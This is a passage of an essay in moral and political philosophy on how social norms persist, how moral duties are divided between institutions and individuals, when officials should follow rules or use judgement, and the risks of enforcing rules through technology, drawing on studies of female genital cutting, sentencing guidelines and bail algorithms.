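Expectations can sustain a cruel norm as firmly as a kind one. Mackie's other subject is female genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's external genitals, which has no medical benefit and can cause lifelong injury. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students that Mackie cites, 60% of the women thought the practice should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie also describes "belief traps", false beliefs that seem too dangerous to test. Some people in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth, and few mothers would risk testing that belief.

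Mackie predicted that pledges could end female genital cutting, and development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that bring families together to renounce it in public. If his theory is right, nearly all families in a community will cut their daughters or nearly none will. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested this in 45 Sudanese communities in 2013. Parents might not answer a survey truthfully, so the researchers used medical interviews and photographs of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school. Families in the area put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut. In all but one community, some families cut and others didn't, and rates across communities ranged from low to high without a gap. Some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so expectations about marriage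 probably mattered to them, but those expectations did not force everyone in a community to make the same choice.

Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) also tested Bicchieri's conditions in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*. Of 5,163 adults, only 6.3% wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and only 0.5% thought their neighbours would approve of it. Even most of those who wanted it expected disapproval, so neither of Bicchieri's expectations can explain their preference. But people were more likely to favour cutting if those they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from also favoured it. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their views, and an earlier survey using indirect questions put support in the same population at 22%. Support had also been falling for years, so the results might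 also fit a norm that was already collapsing.

Public pledges may still help where cutting isn't a strict convention. *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation*, a review of research from 2008 to 2020, found public declarations highly effective at preventing further cases when organisers kept supporting the community afterwards. In a simple coordination game, that support should become unnecessary once enough families have stopped. Where families who cut live next door to families who don't, campaigners may have to keep persuading households one at a time.

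## Dividing moral work between institutions and individuals

The duty to help strangers is much less definite than a family's pledge not to bind its daughters' feet, because however much a person gives, somebody else still needs help. One influential answer is that institutions should take over most of this duty and leave individuals free to live their own lives.

### How much morality asks

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. But a donation can also save a child far away, and the donor could then save another by giving again. *Oughts and Cans* (Lichtenberg, 2010) explains that Singer's early work concluded that people should keep giving until they are almost as badly off as those they help. Lichtenberg adds that even the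 duty not to harm people is harder to keep than it used to seem, since ordinary shopping and travel can contribute to climate change or pay for goods made in harmful ways.

Philosophers call this the demandingness problem. It is most severe for act-consequentialism, which requires people to do whatever has the best results. Critics argue that this theory can't be right because it asks too much of people. In *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Miklós and Tanyi (2024) distinguish several things "too much" might mean: more sacrifice than people really owe, more than they have good reason to make, more willpower than they have, or more knowledge of consequences than anyone could have.

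The political philosopher Robert Goodin replies that the fault lies with people, who give too little. If morality required only what people were willing to do, bad behaviour would become excusable as soon as it was common. Lichtenberg accepts this danger, but thinks that a morality meant to guide action has to take into account what ordinary people can manage. What people can manage can change. Lichtenberg has never run an eight-minute mile but could almost certainly train to do it, and people may likewise find it easier to help strangers if their circumstances change.

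### The institutional answer

The case for giving the work to institutions runs roughly as follows:

1. Some moral demands are impartial, because everyone's life matters equally.
2. People also have legitimate aims of their own, such as bringing up their children, and may give these special weight.
3. Institutions can meet the impartial demands at a tolerable cost to each person.
4. People who support just institutions and do their part in them may therefore otherwise pursue their own aims.

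The American philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced the idea of an ethical division of labour in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1979) and developed it in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). There he argues that everyone sees the world from two standpoints. From the personal standpoint, my own child matters most to me, but from the impersonal one I can see that other people's children matter just as much. A welfare state can look after other people's children on my behalf while I look after my own. As Daniel Cohen explains in a 1993 review of *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel's test for a legitimate political system is that nobody could reasonably object that it neglects their interests or asks too much of them.

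Nagel doubts that people will support such a system. They have to vote for it and pay for it, but democratic politics encourages them to treat public institutions as a means to their private ends. He thinks well-off people might accept more redistribution if they saw society as responsible for the inequalities it allows as well as those it causes.

John Rawls made the best-known division of moral work between institutions and individuals in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that principles of justice apply first to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions that shape people's chances in life. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, quotes Rawls's warning against confusing these principles with the ones that apply to individuals. Rawls's difference principle, which applies to institutions, permits economic inequalities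 only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. A government designing a tax system has to consider this, but a plumber setting a price does not. Nagel, in *Rawls and Liberalism*, describes the view that if the structure is just, so are the inequalities that result from people's choices within it. Individuals have a "natural duty" to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing, at least when the burden on them isn't too great.

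In a symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé (2005), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes the division as a way to accommodate different values, and denies that it is an excuse for selfishness. A judge should be impartial between strangers, but a parent who loved every child as much as their own would be a bad parent. Scheffler therefore makes institutions mainly responsible for justice and equality, so that people can respond to other values in their personal lives. In her reply, Véronique Munoz-Dardé asks whether any values are distinctively political.

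### Making duties definite

Institutions can also settle what people owe. Suppose a thousand people hear about the same hungry family. They may all send food, or each may assume that somebody else will. The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Mediating Duties* (1988) that institutions need to assign duties to help strangers, because a person's right to food doesn't settle who must provide it. Shue added that people need breaks from their duties, which they can have only if others take a turn. Lichtenberg finds the same vagueness in the Kantian tradition, which treats helping others as an "imperfect" duty and leaves people to decide when, whom and how much to help.

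Deciding how to help others is itself a burden. Miklós and Tanyi point out that even trivial requests for help become oppressive if they never stop. If an employer deducts a contribution from each month's salary, employees don't have to choose a charity and an amount several times a day.

Institutions create moral work as well as removing it. Williams (2006), in *‘Infrastructures of Responsibility’* (a phrase borrowed from Scheffler), argues that liberal societies depend on a dense network of roles, in workplaces and clubs as much as in government. For example, a manager responsible for both profit and safety will often forget about safety, because overloaded people tend to simplify their duties. If the firm appoints a safety officer and a public agency inspects the factory, the manager has less to think about, but the officer and the inspector have duties that nobody had before. They also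 need judgement and initiative, because no list of rules could cover everything a good safety officer does.

Williams accepts that the greatest harms, as well as the greatest benefits, have come from institutions. The remedy he favours is openness, which means that members can speak out or leave and that different organisations check one another. This seems more promising than relying on individual conscience, because few people speak out when an institution is corrupt, and those who do rarely achieve much. (Who is to blame when an institution does wrong is a separate question.)

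Sharing a sacrifice can also make it smaller. Lichtenberg observes that much of what people need depends on what their neighbours have. Someone needs a car in a town where everyone drives and the buses are bad. Adam Smith noted that a man needed a linen shirt if respectable people wore them. A family that is alone in giving away a tenth of its income may therefore lose more than it would if every family on the street did the same. Sharing the sacrifice removes only part of the loss, since everyone still has less to spend on heating or dentistry.

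Minor circumstances also affect whether people help. In a 1970s experiment that Lichtenberg describes, seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those running late. Making it easier to help may leave people's characters unchanged, but Lichtenberg thinks relieving suffering matters more, and that people will always face plenty of other tests of character.

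### Famine relief by gift and by tax

In a hypothetical country, a million well-off people each earn $50,000 a year. A famine abroad threatens another million people, and feeding each of them until the next harvest costs $100. The government could leave relief to private giving or pay for it with a tax, which costs an extra 5% to collect.

| Arrangement | People who pay | Cost to each | Share of income | People fed |
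|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives an equal share | 1,000,000 | $100 | 0.2% | 1,000,000 |
| One in ten gives an equal share | 100,000 | $100 | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| One in ten covers the full cost | 100,000 | $1,000 | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| One in a hundred covers the full cost | 10,000 | $10,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 |
| Tax | 1,000,000 | $105 | 0.21% | 1,000,000 |

If a share *s* of the population gives, each giver must pay $100 ÷ *s* to feed everyone. Relief looks extremely demanding in the fourth row only because 99% of people aren't helping. This is the best evidence for the premise about tolerable cost, although a larger or longer disaster would raise the figures in every row.

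The tax also deals with free riding. Someone who values feeding a stranger at only one cent won't donate $100 to do it. But the tax would feed a million people, which the same person values at $10,000, and would cost them only $105. They can therefore consistently vote for the tax and never give to charity. Once the tax passes, they will try to evade it, because evasion saves them $105 and leaves only one more person hungry. The tax therefore needs enforcement, and employers would do much of this by reporting wages to the tax authority, as they do in Denmark.

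Actual governments often direct aid to allies, and most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on it. There is also no world government to levy the tax. Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that without one, egalitarian justice doesn't apply between countries and only humanitarian concern does. That would limit claims about global inequality but not claims for famine relief, which is humanitarian on any account.

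### Whether a just structure needs just people

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Rawls asks too little of talented people. Suppose a society has equal numbers of talented and untalented workers, and the talented can work either ordinary or longer hours. The incomes below are invented.

| | Talented worker | Untalented worker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, ordinary hours | 20 | 20 |
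| Higher pay for the talented, longer hours | 36 | 24 |
| Equal pay, longer hours | 30 | 30 |

If the talented refuse to work longer hours for 30, the difference principle selects the second row, because the worst off get 24 instead of 20. The inequality then counts as necessary. Cohen replied that it is necessary only because the talented insist on it, and that they could choose the third row and would do so if they really believed in the difference principle.

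Cohen compared them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The reasoning may be sound, but the kidnapper can't decently offer it, because the kidnapper makes the second claim true. Cohen concluded that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos as well as just laws, so that people don't use their bargaining power to take as much as the rules allow.

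Defenders of Rawls can reply that longer hours may be miserable, in which case paying 30 to everyone would treat the talented worse than the rest. Cohen accepted that people may ask for compensation for unusually burdensome work and pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, so the disagreement is partly about how much extra pay this justifies. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) suggests that it may be too much to ask one talented person to take less while others in the same position earn high rewards. It also gives Cohen's likely answer, that a theory of an ideally just society shouldn't take those other people's greed for granted.

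The philosopher Andrew Williams raised a more practical difficulty. He thought principles of justice should be public enough for people to see whether others follow them. People can check whether their neighbours obey a tax law, but they can't easily tell whether a surgeon who demands more money is exhausted or greedy. Cohen answered that it is also hard to know whether someone is free of racial prejudice, yet a society full of prejudiced people would hardly be just.

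Cohen seems right that obeying just laws isn't always enough. How much this matters depends on how hard the talented bargain. If they would work longer hours for 31, the untalented could have 29, and an egalitarian ethos would add almost nothing. If they insist on 36, the ethos is worth 6 to every untalented worker. Cohen's ethos is still much less demanding than Singer's principle, since the talented earn 30 and can spend it as they like.

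### One set of principles or two

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), the legal and political philosopher Liam Murphy argues that the same basic moral principles apply to institutions and individuals. It may be sensible to leave much of the moral work to institutions, because this lightens everyone's burden, but institutions are only a means of doing that work. Murphy thinks it would be perverse to say that people ought to build institutions that relieve poverty but needn't care about relieving it themselves. Sometimes they could do more good by giving money directly than by working for institutional reform.

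Miklós and Tanyi hold institutions and individuals to the same standard of producing the best results. But like most act-consequentialists, they advise people to decide by following rules, including those of their own roles. This raises an old problem. If people know that the rules are only tools, they may break them whenever an exception looks useful. If only a small elite knows, it has to keep the true morality secret, which critics call "Government House utilitarianism". Miklós and Tanyi propose public procedures for changing rules, such as those for amending a constitution, so that everyone can know what the rules are for without being free to rewrite them.

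The reply works as a defence of institutions, but Miklós and Tanyi concede most of Murphy's point, since they think people should still help directly when this would clearly have better results, as with some cheap and effective health charities.

Rawls also wanted separate principles because a long series of fair sales and inheritances can leave a few families owning most of the land. Nobody could foresee this from a single sale or prevent it by refusing to sell, but an inheritance tax can correct it without anyone having to think about it in daily life. Murphy can agree that the tax is the better tool, but the example still shows that "prevent large concentrations of wealth" would be useless advice to someone selling a field, which is a large part of what Rawls needed to show.

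### When institutions are unjust or missing

The division of labour described so far works only if institutions do their share. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, argues that when they don't, individuals must do the work. If a society has a duty to end an injustice, its members must have duties to contribute, because nobody else can carry out the society's duty. Well-off people who believe that everyone should have a decent minimum are therefore committed to much larger sacrifices than they usually think.

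Berkey considers several ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is to have the super-rich pay, but in the United States it would take a large percentage of their income just to end the clearest cases of deprivation. The reasons for charging them so much would also support a more equal society, which would cost ordinary well-off people a great deal too. Another is to say that one person's sacrifice makes little difference, but a group can't meet a collective duty if every member may use that excuse. A third is to object that well-off people who give alone fall behind their neighbours and put their children at a disadvantage. Berkey doesn't think this justifies refusing to give. However, Lichtenberg's point about shared sacrifices suggests that the disadvantage is real, and it could reasonably affect how much people owe.

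Miklós and Tanyi are more optimistic. They argue that in a country with reasonably good institutions, people can make gradual reforms without devoting their lives to them, and later generations will benefit. In a failed state, reform is so unlikely to work that consequentialism doesn't generally require people to attempt it. On helping people in other countries, they cite evidence that countries develop mainly through better institutions and that aid can do harm, for example by drawing doctors out of public hospitals. They conclude that efforts to help are either ineffective, and so not required, or effective and not systematically too demanding.

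This last step seems too quick. A health programme may become wasteful if donors expand it enormously, but one person giving away half their income won't do that. As long as most people give little, a willing donor can keep finding effective ways to help, and the demands on that donor keep growing, as Singer said.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that it is unfair to require more of people who do their part because others refuse to do theirs. If each of a hundred people should give $100 to relieve a famine, someone who gives $100 owes no more, even if the other ninety-nine give nothing. This fits the common feeling that the ninety-nine shouldn't be able to increase what the hundredth owes by refusing to give. But suppose two children are drowning, and another passer-by and I could each save one. If the other passer-by walks away, it is hard to believe that I may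 save one child and leave the second, at least when saving both would only get my clothes wetter.

A willing giver in the famine therefore probably owes more than an equal share when the extra cost is small, even if there is some limit. If one person in ten is willing to give, $1,000 each would feed everyone, which is a modest 2% of income. If only one in a hundred is willing, each would have to give 20%, and Murphy's complaint about unfairness becomes much stronger.

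The giver also has to choose between feeding people and campaigning for the tax. With one in ten giving $100, private donations leave 900,000 people hungry. Another $1,000 would feed ten of them. Spending it on the campaign would do more good on average if it raised the chance of the tax passing in time by more than about one in 90,000. That may be realistic in a democracy with a close vote coming. Under a dictatorship the chance may be practically zero, in which case spending the money on food would do more good.

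## Rules in place of judgement: errors, exceptions and disobedience

The famine tax would need a rule about who pays. If everyone who earns at least $50,000 owes $105, the tax takes money from a nurse who spends most of each salary on a parent's medical bills, and exempts a retired landowner with a fortune but little income. Better drafting can reduce such mistakes but never remove them all, because whoever writes a rule has to choose in advance a feature that officials can check, and that feature rarely matches the rule's purpose exactly.

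### Cases the rule gets wrong

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. Many rules are both. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16. Its purpose is to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some careful 15-year-olds and admits plenty of reckless adults. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in a situation that nobody foresaw.

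For Schauer, following a rule means obeying it even when it gives the wrong result. A waiter who admits or turns away each animal based only on whether it will bother the diners is treating the restaurant's "no dogs" rule as a rule of thumb. A more cautious waiter might still judge each animal separately but give some weight to the benefits of having a rule, such as letting people with allergies know what to expect. A waiter who turns away all dogs has handed the decision over to the rule entirely. This makes the restaurant predictable, but the waiter will sometimes look foolish for turning away a dog that would have bothered no one.

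### Equity

Aristotle gave the classic remedy in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws must be general, but human actions vary too much for any general statement to be right about all of them. Lawmakers therefore provide for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle thought that when an exception comes up, it is right to correct the law as the lawmakers would have if they had been there. He called this equity and compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent around each stone. Private people can be equitable too, by accepting less than the law would give them.

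In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a teenager in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The law of wills made no exception for murderers, but in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) the court refused to let Palmer inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. It is hard to imagine a legislator wanting any other result. Schauer notes that the court's view was long a minority one among American courts, and a significant number let killers inherit where no statute forbade it. Judges who did so often made clear that they disliked the result, but they thought the power to correct the law belonged to the legislature. A judge who can correct the law in an obvious case can also "correct" it in a doubtful one.

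Schauer thinks American law mostly takes a middle course. Judges follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to, and they look only briefly for such reasons. Slightly bad results therefore stand, as do some fairly bad ones, but terrible ones usually don't. For example, one federal statute required filing before December 31, which was obviously a drafting mistake, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that people who had filed on December 31 were too late.

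Officials usually have more freedom to excuse people from a rule than to extend it. If a rule bans dogs, letting in a guide dog seems a smaller use of power than using the rule to keep out a bear. Equity therefore tends to help people to whom a rule wrongly applies, and does less about those it wrongly fails to cover.

### The cost of deciding in advance

A legislature could require people to drive safely instead of setting a speed limit. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard, because someone has to work out what it requires in each case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to settle the details beforehand, while standards usually take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards.

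Suppose it costs $1 million to research and write a good set of speed limits and only $100,000 to write "drive safely". Suppose also that each use of the standard costs $50 more than reading a sign, once drivers' uncertainty and expert evidence are counted. The rule becomes cheaper after 18,000 uses, which a busy road reaches in a day or so. For something that happens rarely and differently each time, such as an unusual surgical emergency, the research might never pay for itself. Rules also tend to influence behaviour more, because people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

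Over- and under-inclusion can make rules look worse than they are. Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be very detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely. "No dogs except guide dogs" is still a rule, and it makes fewer mistakes than "no dogs". But each exception takes effort to write and learn, and gives people another way to cheat, such as buying a guide dog's harness for a pet.

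### A thousand cases

Even if following a rule leads to some mistakes, it may lead to fewer than letting people decide without it. For example, an office that handles 1,000 applications for emergency housing could apply a fixed rule, which would get 80 of them wrong, or let its officials use their judgement. Most, but not all, of these officials are careful.

| Who decides | Cases | Error rate | Mistakes |
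|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Careful officials | 700 | 4% | 28 |
| Careless officials | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| All officials together | 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |

Even if 70% of officials do better than a rule, an office where everyone handles the same number of cases can make fewer mistakes by using the rule, provided the other 30% make enough extra mistakes without it. Schauer argues more generally that officials who can depart from a rule when it seems silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly. Careless officials probably believe they are careful, so an official's confidence is a poor reason to depart from the rule.

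The result depends on the numbers. If *w* is the share of cases that go to careless officials, judgement produces 40 + 160*w* mistakes, which is fewer than the rule produces when *w* is below a quarter. Judgement is also better if the rule's mistakes are, on average, more than 10% worse than the officials' mistakes. That could easily happen, since officials following a rule may have to refuse a family whose desperate situation any of them would have noticed. If the office could tell which officials were careful, it could let them decide and bind the others to the rule, which would cut the total to 28 + 24 = 52 mistakes.

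From 2016 to 2020, judges in one American city could similarly override an algorithm that recommended whether to release each defendant before trial. They did so for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

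The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they seem to have relied on relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

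A court would have difficulty picking out the better judges from their CVs, because the two groups had similar politics and years of experience, though the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would have to track the judges' results, and even those would measure only misconduct. If a judge released a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant had three children to support, the decision would count as a mistake in the figures, though the judge might have had a good reason for it.

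### American judges and the sentencing guidelines

Sentencing in the American federal courts has moved from judgement to rules and most of the way back. A 1974 study found that a defendant who got three years from one judge could have got twenty from another. In 1984 Congress responded by creating a commission to write guidelines. These set a range of sentences and were effectively mandatory. In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Further decisions in 2007 gave judges more freedom.

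Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare judges without worrying that some get worse criminals. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, reports an earlier study in which the expected gap between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months just before sentencing guidelines took effect to 3.9 months in the years after. Yang then examined what happened when *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. A judge one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after further court decisions in 2007.

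The gap kept widening for some years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) measured the spread between the harshest and most lenient judges in 30 cities, relative to each city's average. The average spread rose from 18.2 percentage points in the first period after *Booker* to 23.7 in the second and 27.6 in the third, though the increase slowed after 2011.

This is good evidence that rules make judges sentence more alike, but not that the sentences are more just. Suppose two similar offenders each deserve 40 months. A mandatory guideline of 60 months treats them equally but is wrong by 20 months each time, while two judges who give 35 and 50 months treat them unequally but are wrong by only 5 and 10. The guidelines may well have been too severe. Law360 reports that in Chicago, even the least lenient judges were giving sentences below the guideline minimum, which the law professor Douglas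 Berman saw as growing dislike of overly harsh guidelines. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best and only 3% preferred the mandatory one, though judges have an obvious interest in keeping their discretion.

Rules that bind judges also leave other people's discretion untouched. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges that carry a minimum sentence, which judges still have to impose. In the version published in 2014, Yang found that prosecutors seem to use these charges selectively, depending on which judge has the case. Stricter rules for judges might therefore shift power to prosecutors, who give fewer public reasons for their decisions.

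The effect of discretion on racial bias is less clear. In *Free at Last* (2015), Yang found that after *Booker*, black defendants received two months more in prison compared with white defendants. But Yang's earlier paper cites other researchers who found no significant change in racial gaps in sentence length.

### Officials at the counter

Judges have time to hear a case and lawyers to explain it, but most people deal with the state through a benefits clerk, a police officer or a teacher. A benefits office might require a utility bill as proof of address. A woman who left her violent husband last week and is sleeping on a friend's sofa won't have one. A clerk who accepts a letter from the friend instead is making the kind of exception Aristotle recommended, in five minutes and without a court.

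The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that decisions like this largely determine what a public policy is in practice. He also wrote that front-line workers have more clients than they can serve, so they develop shortcuts, make people wait, and may favour the clients who are most likely to succeed. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, describes in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) how such workers can become indifferent, get too involved with a few clients, or start treating everyone as a likely cheat. Zacka still thinks discretion is unavoidable, because rules are often vague and sometimes conflict. He hopes that colleagues with different temperaments will balance one another.

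Studies like these are much better than statistics at showing what a good official notices. They don't show how often officials notice it, so the housing office can't use them to work out whether its staff would make 88 mistakes or 50. But they do give a reason to expect that the rule's mistakes will fall heavily on people in unusual situations, who are often those in most trouble.

### When nobody can disobey

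If the clerk refuses to bend the rule, the woman might still write down her old address and hope that nobody checks. Some designs remove this possibility too. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this technological management, which means making a forbidden act impossible instead of merely prohibiting it. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) describes the reaction when a drone sighting closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Some people wanted a rule that widened the no-fly zone. Others wanted drones that could not fly near an airport at all, which would limit what people can do without telling them what they ought to do.

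Brownsword notes that people then have less opportunity for non-compliance. This may sound like an advantage, but it matters when the norm is wrong:

1. People who think a rule is unjust can break it openly and accept the penalty.
2. Their punishment makes others look at the rule and may give a court an occasion to reconsider it.
3. If nobody can break the rule, nobody can protest in this way.
4. An unjust rule may therefore last longer when a design enforces it.

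In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama. The police arrested her, the city's black residents boycotted the buses for over a year, and in 1956 the federal courts ruled that segregation on the buses was unconstitutional. If a machine had assigned the seats and locked the others, Parks could not have protested by refusing to move. A boycott or a lawsuit would still have been possible, but the machine would have prevented a kind of protest that one person can begin without money or allies.

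Secret disobedience can matter too. Many American states banned sex between men for most of the twentieth century, and the Supreme Court ended the remaining bans in 2003. By then, many Americans knew gay couples and could see that they did no harm. If the bans had been impossible to break, far fewer Americans would have known such couples.

The reply is that people already accept technological management for some harms. Nobody thinks banks should leave their vaults unlocked to allow robbery as a form of protest, and courts order ignition locks for convicted drunk drivers without much complaint about lost freedom of conscience. Someone who thinks the alcohol limit is too low can still campaign to raise it. Drunk driving endangers other people whatever the driver's reasons, whereas Rosa Parks endangered nobody by staying in her seat. The most useful distinction seems to be between acts that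 would themselves injure someone who hasn't agreed to the risk, where the case for blocking is strongest, and acts whose main effect is to defy a rule, where it is weakest.

Brownsword accepts some blocking as well. In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* (2019), Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that technological management of crime could challenge a community based on respect for the conditions people need to act, but that such a community should not reject it categorically. Brownsword also suggests that a community might keep human officials and breakable rules for the most serious crimes, to preserve some flexibility and let people choose to do right. This is surprising, because people have the most reason to make murder and rape impossible, and potential victims would probably not give up much safety so that a potential murderer could show self-control.

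### Overrides, appeals and expiry dates

Designers can give back some of the freedom that a strict rule removes. Brownsword suggests, for example, an override that might let a passenger take control of a driverless car in an emergency. But people with poor judgement can use an override too. Most of the bail judges made things worse by overriding the algorithm, and the drivers who most needed speed assistance were the most likely to override it. Hospitals often deal with this problem by letting doctors open a restricted medical record in an emergency but logging the access for later review. Doctors can act immediately but have to justify themselves afterwards, and the hospital can also use the log to see where its rule keeps failing.

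Appeals leave the decision to someone else. Brownsword suggests a right to appeal to a human when technology forces or prevents an act, or excludes someone. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law partly does this. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and provides for human involvement where it allows such decisions. But Brownsword doubts that people will always know a decision has been made, or that human reviewers will have the confidence to disagree with a machine.

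Appeals can also create new mistakes, sometimes more than they correct. Suppose the housing rule's 80 mistakes consist of 50 people wrongly refused and 30 wrongly accepted. Half of the 50 appeal, and the appeal panel corrects four-fifths of those mistakes, or 20. But 100 people whom the rule rightly refused also appeal. If the panel wrongly accepts 10 of them, the total falls from 80 to 70. If it wrongly accepts 30, the total rises to 90. The 30 people whom the rule wrongly accepted will not appeal, so those mistakes remain.

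Overrides and appeals deal with single cases and leave the rule in place. An expiry date ends the rule by default, so lawmakers have to return to it if they want to keep it. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the American government, contained an expiry date and lapsed in 1801. But lawmakers can renew a rule with little thought. Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, then extended several of them repeatedly. A useful rule can also lapse because a legislature is busy or deadlocked.

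Software could be given an expiry date as easily as a law, but someone would still have to remove a speed bump. Brownsword suggests that a community might require technological management to be reversible, which would matter most if anyone built restrictions into people's bodies or genes. He also thinks that it should restrict people no more than an equivalent rule would, and that it should not trap them. Where machines block whatever the authorities forbid, people will reasonably assume that anything they can do is allowed, and the authorities should not then punish them for doing it.

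### Whose norm, and who can change it

People often disagree about what a rule is for, and whoever writes it then settles the matter for them. Schauer regards this distribution of power as one of the main functions of rules. Imposing a norm without the right to do so is an abuse of power, even if the norm is better than the existing one. For example, the American constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators. Even if 35 would now serve the rule's purpose better, Congress could not adopt the higher age by ordinary law, because it has no authority to revise the constitution that way.

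People may not debate a rule when it is built into a design. A supermarket can fit its trolleys with wheels that lock at the edge of the car park without giving customers a say. This hardly matters for trolleys, but a company that decides what a billion phones can do has more power than many legislatures. Brownsword therefore wants public scrutiny of private technological management as well as open debate about the state's use of it.

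Brownsword also ranks what regulators should protect. The conditions any human community needs come first, including survival, the freedom to choose one's own aims, and the ability to act morally. A particular community's own values come next, followed by a reasonable balance between competing interests. This ranking works well for a problem like a poisoned water supply but not for abortion, because one side thinks a human life is at stake, the other thinks a woman's freedom to direct her own life is, and both belong in the highest rank. Brownsword acknowledges that people will disagree about what belongs in that rank.

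When a disagreement is mostly about private matters, a tool that each household controls can avoid imposing either side's norm. One example is the television chip that let parents decide whether to block violent programmes. Such a tool isn't neutral when one side believes that somebody else is being harmed. People who think eating meat is wrong don't regard a vegetarian option as a fair compromise for the animals. A majority may then have to impose a norm on a minority that rejects it. In that case, an ordinary law has an advantage over a design that blocks the behaviour, because the minority can break the law openly, ask a court for an exception, and try to repeal it after the next election.

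A mistaken norm can last a long time even when nothing physical keeps it in place. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood services to refuse any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. Hardly anyone disputed the purpose, which was to protect patients from infected blood. But the rule excluded gay men in faithful relationships while accepting heterosexual donors who took more risks. It made more sense when tests for the virus were poor or didn't exist than it did 20 years later. The FDA shortened the exclusion to one year in 2015 and three months in 2020, but didn't switch to asking all donors the same questions about their recent sexual behaviour until 2023.

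Donors who lied on the form could have given little evidence that the rule was too strict, because nobody knew who they were. Some of the evidence came from Britain and Canada, which had already adopted individual questions. Differences between countries can therefore partly replace disobedience as a way to learn what happens without a rule while most people still obey it. A single design built into every car or phone in the world would remove that comparison as well.

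## Impersonal systems and personal responsibility

Under the American blood donation rule, a nurse turned away a gay man who had been with one partner for 20 years, because of the group he belonged to. The nurse hadn't written the rule and may have thought it foolish. This case involves both kinds of depersonalisation, since the rule took no account of who the man was and let the nurse refuse him without having made the decision. Either kind can occur without the other. An employer who reads CVs with the names removed is still responsible for the choice, while a manager who sends an assistant to sack a personal enemy avoids delivering a decision that is entirely personal.

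### Without regard to persons

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of impersonal treatment in *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920. In many older governments, officials held their posts as a favour from the ruler, kept the fees they charged and helped their friends. Modern officials, as Weber describes them, get their posts through their qualifications, receive a salary, follow written rules and keep files. Their authority belongs to the office, so they lose it when they leave. They decide "without regard for persons", and Weber thought a bureaucracy worked better the more completely it kept love and hatred out of its business.

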